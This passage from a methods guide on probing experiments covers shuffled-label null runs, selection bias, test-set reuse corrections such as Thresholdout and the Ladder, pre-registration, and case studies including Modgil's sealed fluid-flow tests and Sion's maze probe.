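$$\frac{1+b}{1+B}.$$

With 19 shuffles the p-value can't go below 0.05, and with 99 it can reach 0.01. These require 2,280 and 11,880 fits. Jeon and colleagues used 500 shuffles for each of three splits in an emotion-recognition task. The shuffled probes had an average macro-F1 of 0.117 to 0.118, and the real ones scored 0.168 to 0.220. No shuffled probe matched the real one, so the p-value was 1/501, or about 0.002. That probe was a simple baseline that uses the strength of five frequency bands taken directly from the recording. It has no layers to choose from, so refitting it for each shuffle was enough. For their layer-by-layer probes, they would also have had to repeat the choice of stage for each shuffle.

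Another version keeps the real labels and replaces the activations with random numbers. It is quick to run, and it catches code that passes labels into the inputs or uses the test set to choose layers or settings. It misses leaks that depend on real activations, such as examples duplicated across the split, because the two copies get different random numbers.

Null runs are especially useful when the pipeline selects features before it fits anything. GateWatch chooses from about 2.1 million yes/no features, three for each of 16,384 SAE features in each of 42 layers. Spanioli and David rank them by how differently they behave in the two classes, using only the examples reserved for fitting (924 in most tasks). Suppose a researcher instead ranked them on 924 examples before splitting those examples into parts. If the features were independent, contained no information, and were each active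 in half of the texts, the best one would still classify about 58% of the examples correctly. It would do about as well on the part later labelled "test", because those examples helped to choose it. A null run that includes the ranking would show the same 58% on shuffled labels.

A null run measures what the search produces when there is no signal, not how much optimism a strong result contains. The standard error on 400 statements is 2.5 points at 50% accuracy but 1.4 points at 91%, and probes trained on shuffled labels may agree with one another less than probes trained on the real labels do. Researchers should therefore not subtract the null inflation from a score of 93.0%. The matched-half check is a better way to estimate the optimism in that score.

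### Two arrangements that are easy to misjudge

Cross-validation doesn't prevent an inflated score if the same folds are used to choose a configuration and report its accuracy. If a researcher runs five-fold cross-validation for 120 configurations and reports the highest average, they may call it held-out accuracy because each probe was tested only on statements it had not trained on. But the reported score is the largest of 120 noisy averages, so it tends to be too high. With 1,600 statements and 80% accuracy, the inflation would be up to 2.6 points if errors were independent across configurations, or up to 0.8 points if their correlation were 0.9.

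In their preliminary runs, Acharya and colleagues reported the maximum score over layers. Their revised method chooses the layer for each fold from the scores on the other two. This needs no extra fits, but, as they acknowledge, the labels in a fold can still influence the layer chosen for it. For example, the layer for fold 1 is chosen from scores on folds 2 and 3, but the probe scored on fold 2 was trained on folds 1 and 3. Full nesting, which they did not do, would repeat the search for each fold using only the other two, and would take 75 fits per model and task instead of 36. They cite the largest difference they measured, 1.9 points, as an indication of how far layer selection can move their results.

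Using test data to choose only the baseline's settings may be a harmless mistake. Suppose a researcher tunes a new kind of probe on validation data and compares it with a standard probe whose settings they picked by test score. Picking settings this way biases only the standard probe's score upward, so if the new probe still wins, correcting the mistake would tend to widen its lead.

In GateWatch, choosing the full SAE probe's settings on test data instead of validation data would have raised its average from 81.66% to 82.60%. The best five-gate rules, chosen on validation data, averaged 80.49%, so their deficit would have grown from 1.17 points to 2.11. That would have worked against Spanioli and David's claim that small rules come close to the SAE probe.

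Whether helping the baseline matters depends on what the paper claims. The same baseline, chosen using the test data, would favour a paper arguing that new methods fail to beat old ones, because the choice raises the old method's score. Kantamneni and colleagues avoid this problem because their test-based choices favoured the SAE probes, as the first section explained. In either case, the reported gap is the wrong size even when the paper correctly identifies the better method. Measuring how much better one method is requires choosing the settings for both without the test data.

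## Using the same test data for experiment after experiment

Choosing configurations on validation data protects the test score of a single experiment. But the running example has three experiments and only one set of 400 test statements, and the researcher reads each test score before planning the next experiment. Scores from such a series can mislead in three ways. The more tests the researcher runs, the more likely one is to pass by luck. Earlier scores influence what the researcher tries later, which is called adaptive reuse. Every score also contains much the same sampling error, so results can agree without confirming one another.

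### Many tests on one sample

If each of ten independent tests has a 5% chance of passing when there is nothing to find, the chance of at least one false pass is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40.$$

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the ten needs a p-value of 0.5% or less. The comparison of two probes in an earlier section had $z = 2.68$, a p-value of about 0.007, which is significant if it is the only comparison in the series but not if it is one of ten. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) applied the correction to a contest on Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions. They compared the leading entry with each of the next nine, and only the entries in eighth and ninth place differed significantly from it.

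Tests on the same statements are not independent, so the chance of at least one false pass is somewhat below 40%, but false passes tend to occur together. Suppose two probes each have a true accuracy of exactly 90%, and the researcher tests, at the 5% level, whether each exceeds 90%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.64, as in the earlier example of two probes from different models, the second test passes in about a third of the cases where the first does, compared with one in twenty if the probes were tested on separate statements.

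The same correlation limits what the researcher gains by averaging. If $k$ probes each have a standard error of $\sigma$ and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the standard error of their average accuracy is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}}.$$

At 91% accuracy on 400 statements, the standard error $\sigma$ is 1.43 points. Averaging the scores of three probes tested on the same statements reduces it to 1.25 points, and adding more probes cannot reduce it below 1.14. Testing the three probes on separate sets of 400 statements would reduce it to 0.83. If experiments 1 and 2 both score about 91% on the same statements, the second score therefore adds little evidence that probes of this kind would reach 91% on new ones.

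Blum and Hardt saw this pattern in the contest data. They divided the held-out photographs in half at random 20 times and scored the top 50 entries on both halves. In any one division, most entries did better on the same half. They attribute this to the entries being related classifiers that failed on roughly the same photographs.

### How many test statements a series needs

For a probe chosen without using the test data, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that its accuracy on $n$ test statements is wrong by more than $\varepsilon$:

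$$P(|\text{measured} - \text{true}| > \varepsilon) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

For $T$ such probes, the chance that at least one score is that far out is at most $T$ times as large. Setting this equal to an acceptable failure probability $\delta$ gives the required number of statements:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2T/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

With an error of 0.05 and a failure probability of 0.05, one experiment needs about 740 statements, and 20 planned experiments that share a test set need about 1,340. Adding planned experiments therefore requires few extra statements. If each of the 20 had its own test set, the total would be about 26,700.

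The figure of 1,340 is valid only if the researcher fixes all 20 experiments before seeing any test score. A plan to fit 120 probes and pick the one that does best on the validation statements counts as fixed, because the test statements don't affect which probe is picked. A plan to try SAE features if raw activations score above 90% on the test statements doesn't count, because a test score then decides which experiment is run.

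Hubis, Wu and Zhang (2019), in *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter*, extend the formula to experiments that depend on earlier results. Their method is to count every experiment the researcher might have run. Suppose the researcher learns only whether each probe passed or failed. There are two possible second experiments, one for each answer, then four possible third experiments, and so on. With $m$ possible answers and $T$ experiments, Hubis and colleagues count

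$$m + m^2 + \dots + m^T$$

possibilities, and this number replaces $T$ in the formula. The next table applies their count to 20 experiments, with the same error and failure probability as before.

| What the researcher knows when designing each experiment | Test statements needed |
|---|---|
| No earlier test result | 1,340 |
| Whether each earlier probe passed or failed | 3,650 |
| Earlier scores, rounded to a whole percentage | 19,200 |
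| Earlier scores, exactly | 43,500 |
| Earlier scores, exactly, but with a new test set each time | 26,700 in total |

By this method, reusing one test set and reading exact scores requires more statements than collecting 20 new sets. These sizes are enough for the guarantee, but a smaller set may give accurate scores because most researchers do not react to a difference as small as that between 91.0% and 91.25%, and so explore far fewer possibilities than the count includes.

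### A high test score from random guesses

Blum and Hardt describe a construction that shows how far the scores can go wrong. It needs no model and no data, only a test set with hidden true/false labels and a way to get scores on it:

1. Write $k$ lists of random true/false answers.
2. Get the test score of each list.
3. Keep the lists that score at least 50%.
4. For each statement, give the answer that most of the kept lists give.

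With $k = 400$ lists and 400 test statements, about half of the lists survive, and these get about 52% right on average. Each surviving list therefore carries very little information about the hidden labels, but the lists are independent, so a majority vote among some 200 of them gets about 71% of the test statements right, compared with 50% of new statements.

For 401 classifiers planned in advance, the formula gives a maximum error of 11 points on 400 statements, with 95% confidence, but the vote is wrong by 21 points. The formula applies to the 400 random lists because the researcher wrote them before seeing any score, but it doesn't apply to the vote, which nobody could have written down without the scores. In general, the error of the vote grows in proportion to $\sqrt{k/n}$, while the error for planned classifiers grows only with $\sqrt{\ln(k)/n}$.

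A common way of working resembles this procedure, though nobody would use the procedure itself in honest research. A researcher tries many small changes to a pipeline, keeps each one that raises the test score a little, and combines them. With only 20 random lists, the vote would score about 55%, so even a short series of experiments can produce an error as large as many of the differences that probing papers report.

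Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated a more realistic case. They generated 10,000 training items and 10,000 test items, each with 10,000 random features and a random label, so no classifier could do better than 50% on new items. Their simulated analyst looked for features that correlated with the label in the training data, then kept only those that correlated in the same direction in the test data. A simple vote of the 500 best remaining features scored over 63% on both the training and test data. Because the two scores agreed, the analyst had no warning that anything was wrong. Dwork and colleagues point out that using cross-validation to check the features would not have helped.

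### Thresholdout and the Ladder

Dwork and colleagues proposed an algorithm, Thresholdout, that stands between the researcher and the test data. The researcher sets a threshold, say 4 points, and a budget. For each probe, the algorithm does the following:

1. It computes the probe's accuracy on the training data and on the test data.
2. It adds a little random noise to the threshold and compares the gap between the two accuracies with it.
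3. If the gap is smaller, it returns the training accuracy. The researcher learns only that the test accuracy is close to it.
4. If the gap is larger, it returns the test accuracy with some noise added, and takes one unit from the budget.
5. Once the budget is empty, it stops answering.

The noise keeps the answers almost the same if any one test statement changes, a property called differential privacy. A researcher who sees only such answers can't fit a probe closely to the particular statements in the test set, however they choose their questions. When Dwork and colleagues repeated their simulation with Thresholdout, the classifier's accuracy on the test data stayed near 50%. In a second simulation, 20 of the features did carry information about the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier.

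This procedure needs one change for linear probes, which often fit their training statements perfectly. The gap between training and test accuracy would exceed the threshold almost every time and quickly use up the budget. Dwork and colleagues' proof also holds for any other estimate used in place of the training accuracy, and the validation score is a natural choice. For the winner of experiment 1, with a test score of 91.0% and a threshold of 4 points, Thresholdout would probably return the validation score of 93.0%. If the test score had been 85%, it would have returned a number near 85% and reduced the budget.

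The formal guarantee requires more test data than a probing study can supply. For 20 questions, an error of 0.05, a failure probability of 0.05 and the smallest possible budget, the theorem's constants require about 4.5 million test statements. Dwork and colleagues do not intend those constants for direct use, and they used weaker settings in their own simulation. But a researcher who copies such settings with 400 test statements can rely only on that simulation, which used 10,000 test items.

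Blum and Hardt's algorithm, the Ladder, is simpler. It reports a new score only if it beats the previous best by a large enough margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. In one version, the improvement has to exceed one standard error of the paired difference. Suppose the Ladder is applied to the two probes from an earlier section, the first with 320 statements right and the second with 332. The second probe's gain is 3 points, with a standard error of 1.65, so the Ladder reports 83.0%. A third probe gets 334 right and differs from the second on 20 statements. Its gain of 0.5 points is below the standard error of 1.1, so the Ladder repeats 83.0%, and the researcher can't tell whether the third probe was slightly better or much worse.

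Blum and Hardt tested the Ladder against the random-guess construction with 4,000 hidden labels, and its scores stayed about as accurate as they would have been for guesses fixed in advance. They also ran it on 1,785 real entries to the photograph contest and got nearly the same ranking as Kaggle's. The contest result shows that the Ladder does little harm to a ranking, but not that it prevents overfitting in practice, because there was little overfitting in that contest.

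Later work found weaknesses. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes an attack that adds one feature at a time, using each new leaderboard record to identify a feature that happens to fit the hidden labels. Ten rounds produce a model that fits those labels well by chance alone. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) notes that a competitor with unlimited accounts can start afresh with each one, and that the guarantee needs about a million test items for an error of 0.01. The number of items needed grows with the cube of the precision, so halving the error takes eight times as many. In *Climbing a shaky ladder*, Hardt (2017) added randomness, which reduced that factor from eight to about 5.7. An ordinary estimate needs four times as many items to halve the error.

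The Ladder also suits a contest better than a series of experiments. A contest needs only the best score, but the researcher in the running example wants to know how SAE features did even if they did worse.

### Why image benchmarks lasted

Reuse has damaged the best-known benchmarks less than this theory predicts. Researchers have compared image classifiers on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 for many years, always with the same labelled test images and exact scores. In 2018 and 2019, Recht and colleagues collected new test images for both, following the original procedures closely, and scored existing models on them. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) reports that accuracy generally fell, but models that did better on the old images also did better on the new ones. This suggests that the new images were harder, because adaptive reuse should have hurt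 the newest models most, as their designers had seen the most earlier scores. Yadav and Bottou found no overfitting when they used new test data for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

These older studies cover only image classifiers. Whether their reassuring results also apply to a set of 400 true/false statements depends on why the benchmarks stayed reliable despite repeated use.

Mania and colleagues propose that the models were alike. Across 66 ImageNet models, they found that two models were both right or both wrong about an image 85% of the time on average, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent. When models make similar errors, one is less likely to stand out by chance, as is also true within one grid. They calculate that this similarity lets ImageNet's 50,000 test images support about four times as many planned models.

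This reason applies fairly well to probes. The two probes in the earlier example were both right or both wrong on 89% of the statements, compared with the 70% expected if their errors were independent, and probes on neighbouring layers of one model would probably agree more. But this similarity also makes agreement between experiments less informative.

The second proposed reason is the number of classes. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) proves that, in the worst case, the number of queries needed to reach a given bias grows at least in proportion to the number of possible labels. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels, the paper's best attack gained only about 3 points from 5,000 queries, even though it started from the outputs of a good classifier. A true/false dataset has only two labels, so it gets none of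 this protection.

Blum and Hardt suggest a third reason. If researchers look at the test score only to see whether they have clearly beaten the previous best, they are in effect using the Ladder. Interpretability researchers often look at more than the score, because they want to know which statements a probe gets wrong. All the guarantees above assume that the researcher sees only scores. If the researcher sees whether the probe got each of the 400 statements right, there are $2^{400}$ possible results, and after a single look the counting argument allows an error of 59 points, which is too large for the guarantee to be useful.

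The size of the test set also matters. For a given number of queries, the bias from the random-guess construction is about 11 times as large on 400 items as on 50,000, and a probing study may draw its conclusion from a gap of two points. But a series of three or twenty experiments uses the test data far fewer times than a public benchmark does. A short series of similar probes is therefore unlikely to be badly biased if the researcher reads only total scores. The risk is much higher if the researcher studies individual test errors and designs the next probe to fix them.

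### Spending a small test set

The first precaution is to set a limit, before the series starts, on how many times anyone may score a probe on the test statements. The researcher records each time and counts it toward the limit, including runs that nobody reports. By Hubis and colleagues' formula, 400 statements support only five pass/fail checks even with an allowed error of 10 points, so the limit can't be based on a formal guarantee. It is still useful because the researcher then makes everyday decisions on the validation statements, where they can study errors as closely as they like.

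Revealing less each time developers use the test data also helps. Hubis and colleagues built a system in which developers never see the test items and learn only which of a few ranges contains the gap between their validation and test accuracy. A second version reveals even less, reporting only the largest gap so far. To support eight rounds of development with an error of 0.01 and 90% confidence, the first version needs about 80,000 labelled items and the second about 50,000.

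A correction for significance tests has to cover the whole series of tests, and the researcher may not know how many there will be. One solution is to set the significance threshold at 2.5% for the first test, 1.25% for the second, and half the previous threshold for each test after that, so the total never exceeds 5%. If some questions matter more than others, the researcher can give them a larger share, provided they decide this before seeing the results. Both this scheme and the Bonferroni correction assume that the researcher did not get the hypothesis from the same test data, so neither corrects for adaptive reuse.

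A private test set makes the limits easier to enforce, because somebody else holds the labels and returns the scores. The organisers of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) and its 2025 shared task, a competition between interpretability methods, kept some of their test data private. Privacy prevents researchers from reading the test items or training on them, but it does not stop adaptive reuse, because the random-guess construction works with scores alone. This is why Kaggle uses one part of its hidden labels for the public leaderboard during a contest and another part for the final ranking. A small group can get some of the same benefit by asking a colleague to keep the test labels and run the scoring script.

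Once the researcher has used up the test set, it can still serve as validation data. Hubis and colleagues' system releases each old test set to the developers when a new one arrives. In the running example, adding the 400 used test statements to the validation part would double it to 800 and reduce selection optimism by about 30%. However, later winners would come from a different selection procedure and could no longer be compared with earlier ones on the old test statements. To keep results comparable, the researcher can instead leave the old test set where it is and continue reporting its scores, but no longer present them as estimates of accuracy on new statements.

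Researchers need a sealed test set for that estimate. If they test once, as planned, on 400 new statements and measure 91% accuracy, the ordinary 95% interval is about ±3 points, regardless of what they did with the old statements. A practical approach for a series of experiments is therefore to explore on the validation statements, compare experiments on the fixed test set, and open a sealed set only for a claim that the researcher intends to publish as confirmed.

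### Three studies that opened each test set once

Modgil (2026), in *Readable Is Not Steerable*, reused the same test data across a series of experiments. These tested whether the internal activations of networks trained on simulated two-dimensional fluid flow are organised around physical quantities such as enstrophy, which measures how strongly the fluid swirls.

Study 1 tested a network that learns to predict the later state of the flow. Modgil split 2,000 simulated flows, keeping all frames of each flow together. The main test set had 276 flows, and a second had another 150 from a range of conditions absent from training. The pre-registration required linear probes on this network to beat probes on an untrained copy by a set margin for at least three of five quantities. One of the three had to be the share of the area dominated by rotation, so that the network could not pass by encoding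 only the strength of the flow. The network reached the margin for three quantities, but not for the rotation share, and it failed two further criteria, so the verdict was "not supported". Without the rotation requirement, the verdict would have been "partially supported", but a network trained on invented, non-physical dynamics would then have passed the same rule.

The test results also showed an unplanned effect. In a comparison network trained to draw the future flow pixel by pixel, one of the directions in activation space that changed least over time followed enstrophy closely, with a correlation of 0.82, against 0.51 in the untrained network. Modgil stopped using the first study's test sets and simulated about 1,000 new flows for exploration, plus 300 that all started with the same energy, rather than trying variations on the same test flows until the effect was clear. Under a rule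 written beforehand, the work would end unless the effect appeared in both new sets. It appeared in both, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.98, against 0.42 and 0.18 in the untrained network.

Further exploration changed the explanation. Networks that only reconstruct the current frame also showed the effect, so predicting future frames was not needed to produce it. Adding VICReg, a training penalty that spreads information across the activations, largely removed the effect.

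Study 2 tested these two findings on 1,005 flows that Modgil had sealed. The data-loading program could open them only if the frozen evaluation script was running and the unaltered pre-registration was in the project's version history. Modgil also recorded a fingerprint (a hash) of every trained network before opening the set, so that nobody could swap in a better one afterwards. The first finding held for both kinds of drawing network, with correlations of 0.86 and 0.80 against a required 0.70. The second required VICReg to lower the correlation by at least 0.20 in both. The correlation fell by 0.34 in one and 0.15 in the other, so the verdict was "partially supported".

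The sealed flows alone would not have produced that failure. Modgil had trained new networks with new random seeds for the main tests, and also scored the networks from the exploration on the same sealed flows. In the old networks, the second drop was 0.26, which would have passed. With three seeds in each group, the difference may be ordinary variation between training runs, but a claim about the method has to hold despite that variation. Relying on the old networks would be like testing a finding about SAE features in experiment 3 on new statements but with the same SAE that suggested it.

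Study 3 moved from reading quantities to controlling them. Modgil designed a network with two "dials", directions in which moving the activations changes one property of the drawn flow. One dial controlled overall strength and the other the spread between large and small swirls. During exploration, Modgil tried several rules for finding the second dial and chose one after seeing results. In the final exploratory design, that rule and the rule for the first dial found both dials in all three networks. The confirmation used five new networks and two new sealed sets, and required both dials to work in at least four networks, but they worked in only three. Modgil gives a 95% interval of 15% to 95% for the success rate, so the study gives little information about how often the design works.

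Two decisions Modgil made after the confirmation show what keeping a used set closed involves. One of the three successes might have depended on a processing step that removed a constant offset from the drawn flows. Rerunning that network without the step would have answered the question but reopened a used set, so Modgil ran the check on exploration data, where the result did not change. Modgil also noticed that an alternative rule for the second dial had succeeded in both networks where the main rule failed. Counting success under either rule would have raised the score from three out of five to five out of five, but it would also have given every network two attempts, so Modgil reports the finding without changing the verdict.

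The series took about 70 hours of computing on one consumer graphics card, and the simulator could produce another thousand test flows on demand with almost no effort. But all the test sets came from that one simulator, so they can't show whether the findings hold for other kinds of flow. In the running example, each sealed set needs 80 new templates, so the researcher will probably have only one or two sets. The lock in the loading program takes no more work for statements than for flows.

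## Pre-registering an experiment on data that have been used before

In the running example, the researcher has settled most of experiment 3 before it begins. The statements, split, grid and selection rule carry over from experiment 1, and the researcher has already read two test scores obtained with them. A pre-registration cannot make the statements unseen again, but it can still fix the remaining choices, which are the SAE, the comparison with raw activations and the result that would count as success. It can also show readers what the researcher knew when making those choices.

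### How the practice reached language-model research

Clinical researchers registered their trials long before psychologists adopted the practice. Psychologists did so after large projects repeated published experiments and often got different results. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) describes the best-known project, from 2015. In that project, 97% of the original results were statistically significant, but only 36% of the repeats were, and the repeats found effects about half as large. Many psychologists blamed choices that researchers make after looking at their data, such as whom to exclude and when to stop collecting.

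Language researchers were slower to adopt pre-registration. In 2021, van Miltenburg and colleagues searched the field's main archive and found four papers that mentioned it, two of which shared their own plan. They proposed lists of questions for different kinds of study and argued for registered reports, in which a journal reviews the plan and promises to publish the study whatever the results. Workshops at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, tried a similar approach in 2020 and 2021, reviewing proposals before researchers ran the experiments.

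Vaccaro offers a template for pre-registering experiments that treat language models as participants, for example in economic games. Researchers who use it must specify the exact model version, the prompts word for word, the main outcome, the decision rule and how they will handle refusals. They must also report how many prompts and models they tried while developing the experiment. If they plan to check a finding on several models, they must list the models beforehand and report every one. They may leave a choice open if they write down how they will make it. For instance, a rule could be to add 500 tokens of context if pilot accuracy is below 20%.

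To show how much these choices matter, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency to shift an estimate towards a number mentioned earlier. The test combined nine models with different system prompts, numbers, questions and rules for outliers, making 2,430 specifications. On a scale where 0 means no anchoring and people typically score 0.3 to 0.6, the results ranged from below 0 to above 1. A researcher could pick three models from different companies that happen to show the effect and present them as a robustness check. Publishing the final experiment's code would not expose this, because it would not include the dropped models.

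Horton and colleagues, economists who run such experiments, see little point in registering one that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that cheap, quick experiments make the problem worse, because researchers can search until something works. The reply also applies to probing, where 120 fits on saved activations take very little compute. But when experiments are this easy to run, pre-registration is also easier to get around, since a researcher can run everything privately and then register whatever worked. The question about earlier tries addresses this only if the researcher answers it honestly.

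The evidence that registration improves results comes from psychology, and it is mixed. Vaccaro cites three studies as early signs that registered research reports smaller effects and more null results. But one of them, by van den Akker and colleagues, found neither difference when it compared registered studies with similar unregistered ones. Another compared ordinary papers with registered reports, which journals commit to publishing even if the results are null, so it can't isolate the effect of having a plan. None of the three covers interpretability. The interpretability studies described below have no unregistered counterparts, so each can show what a plan did in one project but not whether plans make the field's findings more reliable.

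### Declaring what is already known

The first question on the form at AsPredicted, a registration website, is whether the researcher has collected any data yet, and ideally the answer is no. Vaccaro's template also includes a confirmation that data collection has not begun. A researcher with a fixed split can't confirm this, because the statements and their activations are already on disk. But nobody has yet scored a probe on SAE features. A useful declaration therefore lists, for each set of statements, who has seen the texts, the labels, the total scores or the answers to individual statements.

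These kinds of exposure have different effects. Suppose the researcher has already tried SAE features at a few layers and found them about two points behind raw activations on the validation statements. A plan that counts any loss under three points as success then looks much less demanding than it would have before those tries. The plan can still be good, but readers need to know about the tries to judge it.

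Suppose the researcher has read the 36 test statements that the probe in experiment 1 got wrong, noticed that many concern small countries, and picked an SAE trained on geography texts. This is adaptive reuse, and registering the plan afterwards would not remove the bias from the test score.

Earlier use of the test data can also bias the comparison against the new method. If the researcher chose this series' baseline because it scored well on the test statements, its 91.0% score is partly luck, as with the baselines tuned on test data that an earlier section describes.

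It matters who has seen the results as well as what they saw. A colleague who has seen none of the scores can write the sealed statements, or decide how large a loss is acceptable, without being influenced by the scores. Such a colleague may be hard to find in a group that shares a results channel. If there is none, the group should declare that everyone has seen all the results.

A researcher with no sealed data can still register experiment 3 on the old test statements. Fixing the rule before seeing the result would make the analysis confirmatory and prevent the researcher from picking a more flattering comparison afterwards. Registration would not undo adaptive reuse, though. The researcher should report that they fixed the rule before seeing any SAE scores, but that earlier experiments had used the same statements.

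### A registration for experiment 3

In the example below, the researcher set aside two sealed sets of 80 templates each at the start of the series, and a colleague has since written 32 more, for a total of 192 templates, or 960 statements.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Inherited code and data | Pipeline version 1.4, the same as in experiment 2. Stored split file with 1,200 training, 400 validation and 400 test statements. |
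| Already seen | The researcher knows the validation and test scores of experiments 1 and 2 and has read the 36 test errors of experiment 1. The colleague knows the sealed statements and labels but no scores. Nobody has scored a probe on SAE features. |
| New in this experiment | The probe's inputs are the features of one SAE per layer, instead of raw activations. A list gives each SAE's version, width and sparsity. |
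| Grid | 24 layers × 5 regularisation strengths = 120 configurations. If strength 10 wins, add strengths 100 and 1,000 for both SAE features and raw activations. |
| Selection rule | Most validation statements right. Ties go to the stronger regularisation, then to the earlier layer. |
| Primary measure | Accuracy of the winning SAE probe minus accuracy of the winning raw probe on the 960 sealed statements, with a paired 95% interval. The same difference on the 400 old test statements is secondary. |
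| Decision rule | Pass: the whole interval is above −0.03. Fail: the whole interval is below −0.03. Unclear: the interval includes −0.03. Unscorable: a sanity gate fails, or fewer than 900 sealed statements remain after removal of any copies of earlier statements. |
| Sanity gates | A rerun of experiment 1 gets 363 to 365 test statements right. The full search on shuffled labels yields a probe that scores 42% to 58% on the old test statements. A probe on SAE features tells statements about cities from other statements with at least 95% accuracy on the validation statements. |
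| Number of runs | One search and one scoring of the sealed statements. If the program crashes before it prints a score, the researcher restarts it with the same code. |
| Amendments | Until the sealed statements are opened, the researcher may change the plan in a dated note that gives the reason and lists any new results seen. After that, every further analysis is exploratory. |

The primary measure scores both probes on the sealed statements. Comparing the SAE probe's sealed score with the raw probe's old 91.0% would be a mistake, because the colleague's statements may be easier or harder than the old test statements. The comparison on those old statements stays in the plan because it connects experiment 3 to the rest of the series.

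The three sanity gates check for different faults. The rerun would reveal a change in the code or the data, and the shuffled labels would reveal some kinds of leakage. The city test is a positive control, a task that a working probe has to pass. If a probe on SAE features can't identify which statements are about cities, its failure to classify truth is weak evidence about the features. The researcher runs all three gates before opening the sealed statements, so that a broken pipeline does not use them up.

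Plans are often much vaguer than this. A plan such as "We will compare SAE features with raw activations across layers" would let the researcher run 24 comparisons and report the best. With that many tests, SAE features could easily do significantly better on at least one layer by chance, even if the two kinds of input were equally good. A reader can check a plan for this problem by asking whether two people who followed it would have to report the same number.

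If the researcher intends to draw conclusions from reading errors, the plan should cover that too. Van Miltenburg and colleagues suggest writing down which kinds of error to expect, how to sample the examples, how many people will judge them and whether the categories are fixed. For experiment 3, the researcher could register the prediction that SAE features make more errors on small countries, and a list of the countries that count as small. Without the list, the researcher could easily decide after seeing the results that Portugal, for example, counts as small.

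### How often the rule would pass

The registration asks for 960 sealed statements because the rule works badly with 400. In the paired comparison of an earlier section, exactly one of the two probes was right on 44 of 400 statements, or 11%. If the SAE probe and the raw probe also disagree on 11% of statements and are equally accurate, the standard error of their difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.11}{400}} \approx 0.0166,$$

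and the 95% interval extends about 0.0325 on either side of the measured difference. If the two probes get exactly the same score, the interval runs from −0.0325 to 0.0325. It includes −0.03, so the verdict is "unclear". To pass, the SAE probe has to score more than a quarter of a point higher than the raw probe, although the researcher wrote the rule to tolerate a loss of up to three points. When the probes are equally good, this happens only 44% of the time.

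The chance of passing when the methods are equal is the rule's power. For 80% power with a disagreement rate $d$ and an acceptable loss $\Delta$, the number of statements must be about

$$n = \frac{d\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{\Delta^2} = \frac{0.11 \times 2.8^2}{0.03^2} \approx 960.$$

The 1.96 comes from the 95% interval and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The next table gives the chance of passing for other true differences.

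| SAE probe's true accuracy | 400 statements | 960 statements |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points above the raw probe | 85% | over 99% |
| Equal | 44% | 80% |
| 1 point below | 23% | 46% |
| 3 points below | 2.5% | 2.5% |

The larger set increases the chance of a correct pass without increasing the chance of a false one. The two sealed sets together contain 800 statements, which would give 73% power, and adding the 32 extra templates would raise it to 80%. However, using both sealed sets leaves no sealed data for a later experiment.

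A wider margin would require fewer statements. If the researcher accepts a loss of up to five points, 400 statements give 85% power. But a fall in accuracy from 91% to 86% increases the number of errors by more than half, and the researcher has to decide whether a probe that much worse is still useful. That decision should depend on the probe's purpose, because a researcher who starts from the number of statements available can always find a margin that gives enough power.

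The calculation depends on how often the two probes disagree, which the researcher can only guess before fitting both. If they disagree on 20% of statements, the plan needs about 1,740 statements. The researcher can measure the disagreement rate on the validation statements before opening the sealed set, and can register a rule for adjusting the sealed set's size to that rate. If errors are correlated within templates, the required number of statements rises by a factor equal to the design effect.

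The plan needs "unclear" as a separate outcome. With 400 statements and methods that perform equally well, the interval will include −0.03 in 56% of experiments. A plan with only "pass" and "fail" would record all of these as failures, and readers could take them as evidence that SAE features are worse.

Vaccaro notes that researchers can register an estimate and its interval instead of a pass mark. A researcher who only wants to know how large the gap is can specify the measure and the number of statements in the plan, without a pass-or-fail criterion.

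### A sealed test that did not meet its criterion

In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) followed a detailed plan and got a negative result. Sion tested whether a language model's activations contain information about a path that the model does not choose. Gemma-4-31B-it chose between two paths in each of thousands of small mazes described in text. Sion trained a probe on the activation just before the answer to identify the second stop on the unchosen path from six candidates.

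The mazes came in pairs of related versions, and the probe scored only if it was right on both, which random guessing achieves in 1 of 36 pairs (0.028). The grid combined 17 layers, two probe sizes, four regularisation strengths and three seeds, for 408 fits. Sion also wrote down how to break ties. The test would count as insufficient if it had fewer than 180 usable pairs or fewer than 100 groups of related mazes. Otherwise, the probe had to beat each of four baselines, with the lower end of every 95% interval above zero.

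Two early checks changed the study. One small model got only 9 of 16 easy mazes right, below the required 70%, so Sion did not probe it. The original target was the last stop on the unchosen path. In all 300 pilot mazes, this was the stop with the smallest reward printed in the prompt, so a probe could have found it without any information about paths. Sion replaced it with the second stop.

The test yielded 293 pairs from 200 groups. The probe scored 0.020, while a baseline that used seven features of the text and the model's own choice scored 0.195. The probe beat only one of the four baselines, so it did not meet the criterion. It was clearly worse than the text baseline, but its differences from two others were close to zero, with intervals extending about two points on either side.

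The sealed mazes could have been left unused, because the best configuration had already scored only 0.030 on the validation pairs, compared with 0.156 for the text baseline. Sion kept to the plan, which ruled out switching to a more favourable method but did not require the probe to work on an easier task before the sealed mazes were used.

The exploratory follow-ups, which used only development data, showed why this mattered. The probe could not reliably identify even the stops named in the prompt. It represented each candidate by a fixed code for its name, with no information about where the name appeared in the maze. When Sion used activations from the place where the name appeared, the score rose to 0.688. But each maze had only two possible second stops, one on each path, and a control that identified the stop on the chosen path and named the other one scored 0.818.

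The registered test had a weak probe and a target that could be found by elimination. Critics of pre-registration object that a plan does not repair a bad design, and they are right in this case. Even if the probe had met the criterion, the result would not have shown that the activations contain separate information about the unchosen path.

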